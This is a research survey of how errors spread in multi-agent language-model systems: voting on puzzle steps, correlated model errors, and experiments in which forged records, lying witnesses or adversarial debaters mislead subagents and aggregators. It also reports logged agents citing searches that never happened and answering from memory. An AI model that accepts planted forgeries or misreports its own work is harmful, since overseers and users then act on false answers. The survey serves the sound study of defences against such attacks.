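The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 63 for six disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. Meyerson and colleagues note that leading models working alone usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost completely beyond that.

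The MAKER system uses a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, which go into the next prompt without any earlier history.

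The strategy fixes the correct position at every step, so Meyerson and colleagues could test models on random steps of the solution before paying for a full run. Small models made about as few errors per step as more expensive reasoning models. The team chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and calculated that a lead of three votes would give at least a 95% chance of a perfect run. By the voting formula, a three-vote lead is enough only if a single vote is wrong less than about 0.37% of the time.

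MAKER also treats a reply as suspect if it is longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) or in the wrong format, and it discards such replies and asks again. Roughly 10% of replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. In one long reply, the model overlooked that a disk with another on top of it can't move. It therefore found three legal moves when, under the strategy, there should have been only one, and it kept reconsidering until it reached the length limit.

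The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Without voting, an error rate of one in 1,000 would have produced about a thousand mistakes. Three votes settled the great majority of steps, so the extra votes on disputed steps added little computation. A simpler rule, in which the first answer to receive three votes wins, would also have made every move correctly.

### How independent the errors were

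The calculation behind the lead of three assumes that errors in votes on the same step are independent. As a first check, Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 random steps, and it got no step wrong both times. This supports independence, but only weakly. At an error rate of one in 1,000, independent runs would have about a 1% chance of sharing any error. Finding no shared errors in 10,000 steps is still consistent with a shared failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000, or about 300 steps in the full puzzle.

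The full run was a better test of whether errors were independent. If they were, the first two votes would both be wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such steps when they accepted long replies and used a program to repair badly formatted ones. Discarding those replies removed some of the shared mistakes. It hardly changed the average error rate, because long replies were rare, so its main benefit was to make the remaining votes more independent.

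Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the third peg held disks 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2. Disk 2 was on top, and the correct move was to put it on disk 13. In the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce, the model mistook disk 14 for the top disk because it came first in the list, and moved disk 13 onto it. The correct answer won by exactly three votes, so at least eight of the 18 votes were wrong.

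Luck may have helped the voting rule here. The two leading wrong answers contained the same wrong move but different positions, with disk 13 at the start of the list in one and at the end in the other. MAKER counts replies as equal only if both the move and the position match, so the votes for this wrong move were split between two answers. Both positions also had a larger disk on a smaller one. The program that read the replies checked that all 20 disks were present but not that their order was legal. Checking the order would have rejected both answers.

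### Why the puzzle suited voting

Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy to test whether models can carry out a plan, separately from whether they can devise one. They acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle. Every step also had a single right answer, so the system could count votes by exact match, and each position contained all the information the next call needed.

The steps hardly varied in difficulty, either, though step 10,241 was a rare exception. The average error rate per step stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. Voting fails on any step where a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, and one such step can ruin a run.

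### Steps where most votes are wrong

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested the same approach on a puzzle that breaks the condition. Checkers Jumping has n red pieces at one end of a row, n blue pieces at the other and an empty cell between them. The two groups have to swap places, and pieces move only forward, by sliding into the empty cell or jumping into it over one piece of the other color. The swap takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is only 195 for n = 13. Pushkin and Abbé also gave the models a strategy.

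In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini failed at most about 8% of the time on any step. In Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps, but from n = 12 it failed more than half the time on a few steps. The newer GPT-5.2 also failed more than half the time on some steps at n = 15. The table shows how often o4-mini solved the whole puzzle in 50 runs.

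| Method | n = 11 (143 moves) | n = 12 (168 moves) | n = 13 (195 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step per call | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| One step per call, voting with a lead of 3 | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |

A few such steps are enough to cause this collapse, even if the average error rate is low. If a model gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on four of the 195 steps and erred 0.1% of the time on the others, its average error rate would be only 1.3%, but voting with a lead of three would solve the puzzle about 0.3% of the time.

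The models usually chose the right move but then wrote down the new row incorrectly. o4-mini tended to drop a piece from a long run of red ones, and GPT-5.2 tended to add one to a long run of blue ones. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the pieces, like the disks in the Towers of Hanoi, might prevent these errors, but they did not test it. If they are right, a better notation would remove these hard steps without any voting. Someone designing a decomposition tree could make similar changes, but only after finding out which nodes were failing and why.

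#### Looking a few moves ahead

LEAD, the method in the last row of the table, uses more context when replies disagree. It collects n separate replies for the next move and accepts the answer if they are unanimous. If they differ, it prompts the model for the next eight moves in a single reply, both from the current position and from the position one move earlier. It discards replies from the earlier position that contradict the move already made. Each remaining reply counts as one vote on the current move, and voting continues until one answer leads by three votes.

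A model may get a move wrong when the move comes first in its reply, but get the same move right partway through a longer reply. On GPT-5.2's hardest step at n = 15, replies that started at that step got it right 50% of the time. Replies that started one move earlier got that step right 74% of the time, and replies that started two moves earlier always did. The replies that started one move earlier also got their first move right 74% of the time, probably in the same cases, so discarding those that contradicted the move already made would leave mostly correct predictions.

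When Pushkin and Abbé stopped using the earlier starting position, o4-mini's success rate at n = 13 fell from 76% to zero. When they kept the earlier position but removed the extra moves ahead, it was 28%. The full method used about 7 million tokens per solution at this size, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting. With the full method, GPT-5.2 got further than o4-mini, solving every puzzle from n = 13 to n = 16 and 80% of those at n = 17.

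LEAD still depends on disagreement to identify a hard step. At n = 17, the 17 initial replies from GPT-5.2 often agreed on a wrong answer, and LEAD accepted it without looking ahead. Pushkin and Abbé had to increase the number of initial replies to 70. If 90% of replies give the same wrong answer, 17 replies will all give it about 17% of the time, and 70 replies will all give it less than 0.1% of the time.

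### Mistakes that make further mistakes more likely

MAKER succeeded by giving each call only the current position, whereas LEAD let the model work through several moves at once. Whether extra context helps seems to depend partly on whether it is correct. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues tested this with simple addition. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total.

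All but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time, but by turn 15 even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier errors carrying forward don't fully explain the fall.

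The models might have struggled because the conversation was long or because it contained their own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, so they could handle the length. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, just as it did for smaller models.

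Models trained to reason before answering did much better. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were just as accurate at turn 100 even when all the earlier answers were wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Deleting older turns helped the other models. Asking models to recheck their totals worked less well, because they made new arithmetic mistakes while checking or ran out of tokens. Sinha and colleagues tried voting on each turn with one model, and it brought only small gains.

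A decomposition tree avoids much of this problem because its nodes start with fresh contexts. A node that combines subanswers may still read several wrong ones at once, but those errors come from other nodes. The experiment tested only how models respond to a record of errors that appears to be their own.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

If one model fails on a step every time, a different model might get it right. Pushkin and Abbé compared where several models made errors in Checkers Jumping at n = 13 and found far larger differences between models than between repeated samples from the same model. They concluded that the models mostly failed on different steps and suggested combining them, but did not test a combination.

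Results from multiple-choice questions are less encouraging. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. The paper takes this as a sign that the group collectively knew the answers, but if each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

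*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that models tend to choose the same wrong answers, especially if they share a developer or a base architecture. The correlation was higher among more accurate models. This matters for redundancy because better models may fail less often but have a larger share of their remaining failures in common. This may be partly because some wrong options are close to the right one, and good models choose those more often than other wrong options.

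These findings are compatible with the puzzle results because the two measure different things. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong and, when both are wrong, choose the same wrong option 87% of the time. They will give the same wrong answer to about 0.9% of all questions if their failures are unrelated, and to 8.7% if they fail on exactly the same questions. The 87% figure is the same in both cases, whereas Pushkin and Abbé's comparison concerns how much the failures overlap. The source of the errors probably matters too. Miscopying a row of pieces may be specific to one model, while a plausible but wrong legal answer can mislead any model trained on similar texts.

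### Error amplification by architecture

A mixed group also needs some way to combine its members' work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four ways of organizing several agents. They used nine models and six sets of tasks, and gave single agents and groups similar computing budgets. For each arrangement they report an "error amplification" factor:

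| Arrangement | How it works | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 1.0 |
| Centralized | A coordinator assigns work and checks the results | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | A coordinator, with some messages between agents | 5.1 |
| Decentralized | Agents discuss the task with each other | 7.8 |
| Independent | Agents work alone, and the system joins their outputs together | 17.2 |

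The last row cannot mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent. The single agents failed on about 53% of tasks on average, so no arrangement could fail even twice as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites the same factors alongside a proof that also counts against this reading. It shows that if n agents work on separate subtasks with equal error rates and any one error spoils the result, the group fails at most n times as often as one agent. Kim and colleagues used no more than four agents, so under these assumptions the limit would be four times.

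The amplification factors come from an analysis of the text that agents produced while working. Kim and colleagues define them as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. They also compared failure rates, and those ratios were only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent agents, for example, failed on 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times as often as single agents. In a statistical model that included other measures of coordination, the amplification factor was not a significant predictor of success.

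The centralized arrangement most resembles a decomposition tree, with the coordinator as the root. Its effect varied greatly across tasks. The last column shows the centralized arrangement's failure rate divided by the single agent's.

| Tasks | Single agent succeeds | Centralized group succeeds | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 0.57 |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 1.00 |
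| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | 1.02 |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | 1.03 |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | 1.10 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 1.66 |

The financial questions divided naturally, since one agent could study company filings while another read news about regulation. The Minecraft tasks had no such natural division. A single agent could make a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. The group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the crafting. Their messages used up computation that the single agent spent on the task. These results suggest that accuracy depends more on whether a task divides well than on the choice of arrangement. However, the experiments had only one level of delegation, so they don't measure how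 errors build up over many levels.

### From chains to trees

MAKER's chain has about as many steps as a tree with a branching factor of 10 and a depth of 6 has nodes. If every node in that tree were as easy as a move in the Towers of Hanoi, the same voting would probably keep the whole tree free of errors. The chain is a harder test in one respect, because any wrong move spoils the solution, whereas an aggregating node may ignore a wrong subanswer. The experiment therefore can't show how often aggregating nodes would ignore wrong subanswers, or how that depends on the number of subanswers they read.

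Every call in the chain also had the same task and received the complete position, whereas nodes in a tree have different tasks and often receive short summaries.

In an appendix to their paper, Meyerson and colleagues tested a small tree on multiplying two large numbers, and this time the models chose how to split the task. One agent proposed ways to split the problem into two simpler ones and a rule for combining the results. Other agents voted on the proposals, and the system kept splitting each part until it reached a fixed depth of five or the part needed no further splitting. Agents also voted on the answers to the smallest parts and on each combined answer. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

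This experiment is closer to the trees in Christiano's proposals than the million-step run was, because it used voting for the splitting and combining steps as well as for the individual answers. But multiplication can be split by exact rules that always produce a valid split. The experiment also varied the number of votes at a fixed depth, so it does not show how errors grow as a tree gets deeper.

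Accuracy on single steps can be a poor guide to performance on a branching task. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, asked small models to build segment trees, a data structure in which each entry summarizes two entries below it. The models were nearly perfect on the individual operations. On the whole task, accuracy quickly fell to almost zero as the problems got larger, both for the untrained model and for one trained only on single operations. A model trained on whole tasks did much better, but its accuracy also fell sharply. Each model did all its work in one reply, so it had to find earlier results in its own text to merge them. A decomposition tree would remove part of this difficulty by giving those results to the merging node.

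The sales-tax experiment by Santos used separate calls on a task with branches. A single agent making all five decisions reached the right final answer 72% of the time, compared with 77% for five agents making one decision each. Two intermediate ways of dividing the decisions each reached 83%. When agents had broad jobs, the first mistake tended to come early, when they decided which country's rules applied. With five narrow agents, it tended to come in the last decision, which combines the others. The test had only 40 invented cases, and the advantage of the intermediate divisions over five agents fell short of the threshold Santos set in advance. Still, the shift in where mistakes began is what one would expect if finer splitting makes each question easier but the answers harder to combine.

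## Language-model experiments on misleading subanswers

The sales-tax agents made honest mistakes, but an aggregating node can also receive a subanswer chosen to mislead it. How far the error spreads then depends on s, the chance that one wrong subanswer spoils its parent's answer. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured something close to s for language models. The results vary widely, and much of the variation seems to depend on whether the node can see the evidence behind the subanswer.

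### Forged records and weaker readers

In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), Wang and Mannby tested Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. In both, a main model can hand part of a task to a *subagent*, a separate model that does the work and reports back. The main model then acts as an aggregating node with a single subanswer below it. Wang and Mannby also wrote a short program that delegates the same way, so they could control every instruction.

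In each trial, the model was asked a question about an invented event, such as who designed a treaty, and the question had two possible answers. A folder held a genuine record with the right answer and at least one forged record that supported the wrong one. A trial counted as a failure if the model gave the wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly without the forged records.

The forgery could be a notice amending the genuine record, a senior archivist's note claiming that others had misread it, several sources repeating the false answer, or a combination of all three. A careful reader could notice that these forgeries were older than the record they claimed to correct and lacked a catalog line that every genuine record had. A "clean" version of the amendment notice had neither flaw.

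In Claude Code, the strong model was Opus 5 and the weaker one was Haiku 4.5. In Codex, they were GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, respectively. The table gives failures out of total trials. A dash means Wang and Mannby did not run the comparison.

| System | Forgery | Strong model reads | Weaker model reads | Strong delegates to weaker | Strong delegates to equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Notice | 31/180 | – | 128/180 | – |
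| Claude Code | Clean notice | 175/180 | – | 173/180 | – |
| Claude Code | Archivist's note | 1/180 | 22/180 | 20/180 | 0/180 |
| Claude Code | Combination | 1/180 | 136/180 | 75/180 | 0/180 |
| Codex | Notice | 172/180 | – | 180/180 | – |
| Codex | Clean notice | 180/180 | – | 180/180 | – |
| Codex | Archivist's note | 0/180 | 58/180 | 44/180 | 1/180 |
| Codex | Combination | 99/180 | – | 122/180 | – |
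| Codex | Repetition | 0/180 | – | 0/180 | – |
| Own program | Combination | 27/180 | – | 149/180 | – |
| Own program | Repetition | 0/540 | – | 553/900 | 11/540 |

Wang and Mannby emphasize four rows in which the strong model failed twice in 1,080 trials when it read the files itself. Delegating to a weaker reader raised the failures to 20, 75 and 44 out of 180 in three of those rows, and to 553 out of 900 in the fourth.

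However, strong models did not reliably detect forgeries. GPT-5.6-sol accepted the amendment notice in 172 of 180 trials, although both signs of forgery were visible. Both products accepted the clean notice almost every time, with or without delegation, which seems reasonable because nothing in the file distinguished it from a genuine amendment. Repetition never worked in Codex, with or without delegation, and files that gave direct orders to automated readers failed wherever Wang and Mannby tried them. Delegation therefore adds the most risk when a forgery can fool the weaker reader but not the strong one.

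### What the controls rule out

Wang and Mannby tested whether delegation causes errors simply because reports garble information. They repeated the delegated trials without any forgery, and neither product failed in 180 trials. They also replaced the weaker subagent with a copy of the main model, and failures almost disappeared. In their own program, three pairs of equal models failed between 1 and 6 times in 180, while five pairs with a weaker subagent failed between 92 and 148 times.

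The instructions also differed. When the strong model read the files itself, it had to choose between two names. When it delegated, it usually asked the subagent to summarize the files. Wang and Mannby designed a control that gave the subagent the original question word for word, but they could run it only in their own program, and the paper gives no figures for it. The difference in instructions may therefore explain part of the effect, but probably not most of it, because equal-strength subagents also worked from instructions that the main model wrote.

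The subagent's reports, which Claude Code lets researchers read, suggest how the protection disappears. When Opus 5 read the combined forgery itself, it pointed out in all 180 trials that catalog information was missing. Haiku's reports mentioned this in only 96 of 180 trials. Opus then gave the forged answer in 21 of those 96 trials (22%), compared with 54 of the other 84 (64%). With the archivist's note, the corresponding rates were 7% and 13%, a difference that could be chance. Nobody randomized what the reports included, so these comparisons don't prove that Haiku's omissions caused the failures. Opus also took about half as many tool steps when it delegated, which may have given it fewer chances to check.

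The table allows a rough estimate of s. Haiku accepted the combined forgery 136 times when it read the files alone, but the system with Opus above it failed only 75 times. If Haiku accepted the forgery equally often when writing reports, Opus passed on about 55% of Haiku's errors. The same calculation for the archivist's note gives 91% in Claude Code and 76% in Codex. The strong model removed some errors, so the paper's title is slightly overstated. Still, an s of 0.55 is high enough for errors to grow with depth when each node has two subquestions.

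These results have several limits. The facts were fictional, so models could not compare the records with anything they already knew. Most trials used one kind of archive. Smaller tests with an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive gave similar results, with no failures in 59 direct trials and 32 failures in 60 delegated ones. But the attack did not work on a code repository, where a single search could settle the question. When Wang and Mannby measured the same fact twice, the results differed 13% of the time, so small differences in the table mean little. The work is also a workshop paper, which usually receives lighter review than a full conference paper.

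### When the report is all the aggregator has

In a further test, an attacker argued with a worker model to make it accept a false answer. The worker then reported its conclusion to an aggregator that saw neither the argument nor the original passage. Wang and Mannby tried five aggregators, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.

With honest workers, the aggregators made no errors in 780 trials. When a worker had accepted the false answer, the aggregator repeated it in 751 of 757 cases (99%). When Wang and Mannby also gave the aggregators the original passage, the aggregators again made no errors in 780 trials, even though the attacker was still misleading the workers.

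The 99% result follows almost directly from the design, because an aggregator that receives only one plausible report has no reason to reject it. A node with several subanswers may do better, because it can notice when one doesn't fit the others. The perfect result with the passage also comes from an easy case. The passage was short and stated the answer plainly, whereas checking what a tram will cost could mean reading thousands of pages.

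In another comparison, models adopted the same false report more often when it came from a subagent (102 of 120 trials) than when it came as a message from a peer (18 of 39). Models may accept a subagent's report more readily because it results from work they delegated. That would be a disadvantage for decomposition trees, where every subanswer comes from a subagent.

### A misleading minority in a discussion

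Other experiments let agents discuss a question, so that honest agents could challenge a false claim. In *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), ten copies of a model discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. Adversaries kept asserting the same false answer, and nobody had warned the honest agents. Averaged over six models and three question sets, 0.6% of honest agents ended with the false answer when there was no adversary. One adversary raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%.

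Much of the adversaries' influence was not visible in the discussion. With three adversaries, honest agents gave the false answer in 51.6% of private checks but endorsed it in only 19.7% of their messages. A model's prior knowledge poorly predicted how well it resisted false answers. Two models each knew 85% of the facts in one set beforehand, but one ended up giving the false answer on 25% of the facts it had known and the other on 80%.

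Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, studied a case closer to a decomposition tree, because no agent saw the whole history. Five agents each witnessed some of an object's moves and had to work out where it ended up, which their combined observations were enough to determine. A majority answered correctly in 72.5% of runs when everyone was honest, but in 14.2% when one important witness lied, not counting the liar's vote.

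Most of the harm came from the liar's initial testimony. In a test with GPT-5.5, the other four agents found the truth in 93 of 120 stories when the witness left without saying anything useful, but in only 37 when it gave false testimony and then left. One reason may be that the honest agents had little basis for doubt. In a third of the stories, the liar invented a move after the last real one, and someone who had seen the real one might have no way to know that nothing happened afterward.

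A group of agents can still choose a misleading answer when it decides by vote. In *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had two malicious and three honest agents discuss multiple-choice questions for three rounds and then vote. The group chose the attackers' answer 61% of the time on average when the attackers worked separately and 67% when they coordinated. For separate attackers, the rate ranged from 21.5% with one model on general knowledge questions to 94.5% with an older model on logic questions. Three honest agents who agreed on the right answer would have outvoted the two attackers, so the attacks succeeded only when honest agents were wrong or divided.

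Misleading answers had less effect in some experiments. In *MADBench* (2026), three of five agents gave the same wrong answer, but the attack succeeded only 28.3% of the time. At most 3.3% of the honest agents who began with the right answer switched to a wrong one during the debate. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), one to four malicious agents joined eight honest ones, and they mostly prevented agreement and rarely produced a wrong consensus. Longer exposure doesn't fully explain the difference from Huang and colleagues' results, because in five of their six models half of the eventual damage appeared within one round. The models, questions and rules also differed, so a general success rate for such attacks would mean little.

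#### Whether more honest agents help

Huang and colleagues compared groups of nine honest agents and one adversary with pairs of one honest agent and one adversary. On the same questions, 39.3% of honest agents in the large groups ended with the false answer, compared with 45.6% of those in the pairs. The difference could be chance, even though the adversary wrote only a tenth of the messages in the large groups and half of them in the pairs.

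Yan and colleagues added three honest observers who had witnessed nothing. When the observers took part in the discussion, wrong majorities fell by 90%, but correct majorities also became less common. The observers made the group more cautious without helping it find the truth. This caution is useful if a wrong answer is worse than no answer, but a tree is less likely to answer its root question if many of its nodes return "unknown". Additional agents probably help more when they bring evidence of their own.

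These findings are also relevant to Christiano's reliability amplification, which depends on two aligned agents recognizing an adversary's bad proposal. The experiments show that honest agents can't be relied on to spot a bad proposal without some preparation. This doesn't refute his design, because his agents would know that one of them might be adversarial, whereas Huang and colleagues' agents did not.

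### Voting among subanswers

Voting relies on most copies answering correctly and making largely independent mistakes. It at least triples the number of calls. Whether it would help against a forged record depends on how often the forgery misleads each copy. In Wang and Mannby's data, Haiku accepted the archivist's note 12% of the time. If three copies of Haiku failed independently at that rate, a majority would accept the note only 4% of the time. But Haiku accepted the combined forgery 76% of the time, and under the same assumption a majority would accept it 85% of the time.

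It may be fair to treat errors in separate readings of these files as independent. Working alone, Haiku failed on 136 facts with the combined forgery. The delegating system failed on 57 of those, almost exactly the number expected by chance. In Codex, failures fell on the same facts somewhat more often than expected by chance. Rerunning the reader could therefore remove some errors, at least with the weaker forgeries.

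Copies of a node in a decomposition tree should also answer separately and vote before they talk to each other, because discussion can turn separate mistakes into a shared one. In Huang and colleagues' groups with three adversaries, an agent that had not yet accepted the false answer had a 9% chance of accepting it in a round when no honest peer had done so, and a 66% chance when five or more had.

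### Scoring the credibility of sources

A node can instead give more weight to agents that have been reliable. This assumes that past performance predicts future honesty and that someone can judge past answers correctly. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, gave each agent a score between 0 and 1, starting for example at 0.5. After each question, a judge model rated the group's answer from −1 to 1 and estimated how much each agent had contributed to it. Each score then changed by this rule:

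new score = old score × (1 + learning rate × contribution × rating).

Suppose the learning rate is 0.2 and an agent with a score of 0.5 contributes half of a completely wrong answer. Its score falls by 10%, to 0.45, and it takes seven such answers to halve the original score. An adversary can also exploit the rule by contributing half of eight good answers to reach the maximum score, then misleading the group on a question that matters. Christiano raised the same problem about judging a process by its record of true statements.

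Most of the experiments used five small models, three of them adversarial. With one of these models, scoring raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 65% to 75.5%. Plain majority voting did better on these problems, partly because adversaries sometimes switched to the right answer during discussion. The judge, which the system had to call twice per round, was a weak point, and replacing it with a less capable model cut accuracy by 54% in one case. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that when a task needs a stronger judge, giving the task directly to the judge might work better.

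Reliability scores also help less when the wrong answers don't always come from the same agent. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) simulated both cases. When one agent was consistently wrong, the system could learn to treat its answers as evidence for the opposite. When the adversary's role rotated among the agents, the individual scores were no longer useful, because every agent looked equally unreliable. A planted document would have a similar effect on a decomposition tree, since whichever copy of the model read it would give a wrong answer. Scoring documents instead of nodes might help, but a new forgery would have no track record.

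*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticizes an earlier method for relying on how confident agents say they are, which assumes that malicious agents report their confidence honestly. It has the receiving agent judge confidence instead, though relying on self-reports would take less computation.

Luo and colleagues avoid the need for a record by checking each sentence of each message. Their system corrects sentences that a model judges false, scores each agent's suspiciousness by adding up the model's confidence in those judgments, and excludes suspicious agents from the final vote. It reduced the attackers' success rate to about 19%, whether or not they coordinated. It used about twice as many tokens as an unprotected group, compared with 1.4 and 7.7 times as many for two other methods the team tested. The questions suited this approach because they came from standard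 tests of knowledge and reasoning, where a model can often recognize a false statement by itself. No model could tell from memory, however, whether a particular city's unpublished construction estimate was genuine.

### Returning to the original evidence

Wang and Mannby found that access to the evidence protected the aggregator better than any other defense they tested. A main model that read the original record itself did not fail in 40 trials, while a delegating system without a defense failed in 15 of 40. They also tested two partial defenses that use fewer resources. The delegating system failed in 3 of 40 trials when a verifier required the subagent to quote the original record, and in 1 of 40 when the verifier was told only that the files might be unreliable and that it should be skeptical.

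The difference between quoting and skepticism could easily be chance. If the true failure rates were 7.5% and 2.5%, showing the difference reliably would take roughly 300 trials of each. The comparison also counts only forgeries the system accepted, so it misses any genuine corrections that a skeptical node might reject. Quoting gives the aggregator something it can check, but an accurate quotation can still mislead, as some did in Ought's film-review experiment.

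Returning to the evidence works only if the genuine record exists and the node can find it and reads carefully enough to tell it from a forgery. GPT-5.6-sol's failures with the amendment notice show that even a strong model may not read carefully enough. Returning to the evidence also wouldn't settle an argument whose flaw nobody can locate.

Rereading pages to check subanswers can also cancel out the benefit of decomposition. Suppose each of the thousand leaves in the 1,111-node tree reads ten different pages. If every aggregating node reread all the pages beneath it, the total reading would rise from 10,000 to 40,000 pages, and the root alone would have to read 10,000. If each node just above the leaves instead checked one of its ten subanswers at random, and one of the ten was bad, it would have a 10% chance of checking the bad one.

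Checking subanswers creates a more basic conflict in meta-execution, which protects nodes by limiting how much outside text they see. A node that opens a whole record to check a subanswer also exposes itself to anything an attacker has written there. Meta-execution's nodes may all be copies of one capable model, but the equal-strength control still offers little reassurance, because the subagents in that control could read whole files. Yan and colleagues' agents were also equally capable, yet one liar defeated most groups when each agent knew only part of the story.

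As a compromise, nodes could check a record through narrow questions. A fresh node could read only the dates and report whether a correction is older than the record it corrects, while another could look for the catalog line. Those two answers would have exposed every forgery in the table except the clean notice, without showing any node the whole file. But some node would have to identify dates and catalog lines as worth checking. General advice may not be enough. Yan and colleagues had their agents compare timelines and check whether sources were independent, but most groups still failed to find the truth.

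## Failures recorded in working multi-agent systems

In the experiments with forged records, researchers planted the false evidence and knew where to look for its effects. Logs from systems built to do useful work show mistakes that arose on their own, but most of these systems are much shallower than the trees in the theory.

### How deep working systems are

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent plans a research task, starts several subagents that search in parallel, and combines their findings. This is a decomposition tree of depth one. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) uses logs from an equally shallow system, where a manager agent delegates to a single search agent.

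Such systems provide little evidence about how errors grow with depth. With ten subquestions per node and ε = 0.001, distinguishing s = 0.05 from s = 0.2 would take about 16,000 runs at each value on trees one level deep, but only a handful on trees ten levels deep.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides an example of deeper delegation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. The three investigators gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed large nested trees of subagents. Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent missed a large amount of data when making a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

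The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent's summary didn't make clear that an act was deceptive. METR asked a similar agent to review the case, and it made the error worse by suggesting that the first agent might have overstated the problem. METR thinks a human with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. The report doesn't give the depth of the trees or where in them the errors arose.

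### Accepting a single unverified result

The logs of the manager and its search agent come from *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of 148 *traces*, or step-by-step records of a run, assembled at the company Patronus AI. In 117 of them, the two agents tried to answer research questions from the GAIA benchmark. In the other 31, a single agent tried to repair software. These were all benchmark runs rather than work for customers, and the researchers gave the software agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, partly to produce more errors.

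Four people with experience in software and debugging marked each error in the traces and recorded its type, location and impact. Deshpande and colleagues checked agreement between annotators on 63 traces and report that it was high. The annotators found 841 errors, and only four traces had none. But 42% of the errors involved formatting or failure to follow an instruction, so many of them probably didn't change the final answer.

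Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, searched 147 of these traces for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. They kept an error if an attacker could have triggered it, it occurred at the same point in several runs, and it affected steps beyond the one where it began. Of 836 errors, 452 met all three conditions. The table shows how the researchers grouped these 452 errors.

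| Attack the errors might allow | Example from the logs | Traces | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting instructions in a web page | An agent cited a search that never took place | 102 | 154 |
| Corrupting one subagent's answer | A manager planned four searches, ran none and answered from memory | 78 | 110 |
| Signaling that the work is finished | After one failed search, an agent gave an answer and skipped the remaining five steps | 56 | 57 |
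| Replacing an agent during a retry | Agents repeated failed calls without checking that the same source replied | 77 | 131 |

Bappy and colleagues report that in the 78 traces in the second row, 53.1% of the total, the orchestrator (the agent in charge) accepted a single unverified result. Each of these was an opportunity for error. Nobody was trying to mislead the agents, so we can't tell from the logs how often an attacker would have succeeded.

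The figure is also a loose measure of how errors pass between nodes. In the example, the manager never asked for a subanswer, which counts toward ε as the root's own mistake. Being misled by a subagent would count toward s. Since 31 of the 147 traces had only one agent, as few as 47 of the 78 may have involved any delegation. But the 53.1% figure may understate how often orchestrators skip checks, because the study began with labeled errors, and accepting a correct result without checking it would leave no error to label.

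Bappy and colleagues conclude that existing automated evaluations can't detect these weaknesses, because all 147 traces had perfect security scores. But *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes such scores as part of the collection's annotations, not as the output of automated tools. A perfect score may also be reasonable for a run that nobody attacked.

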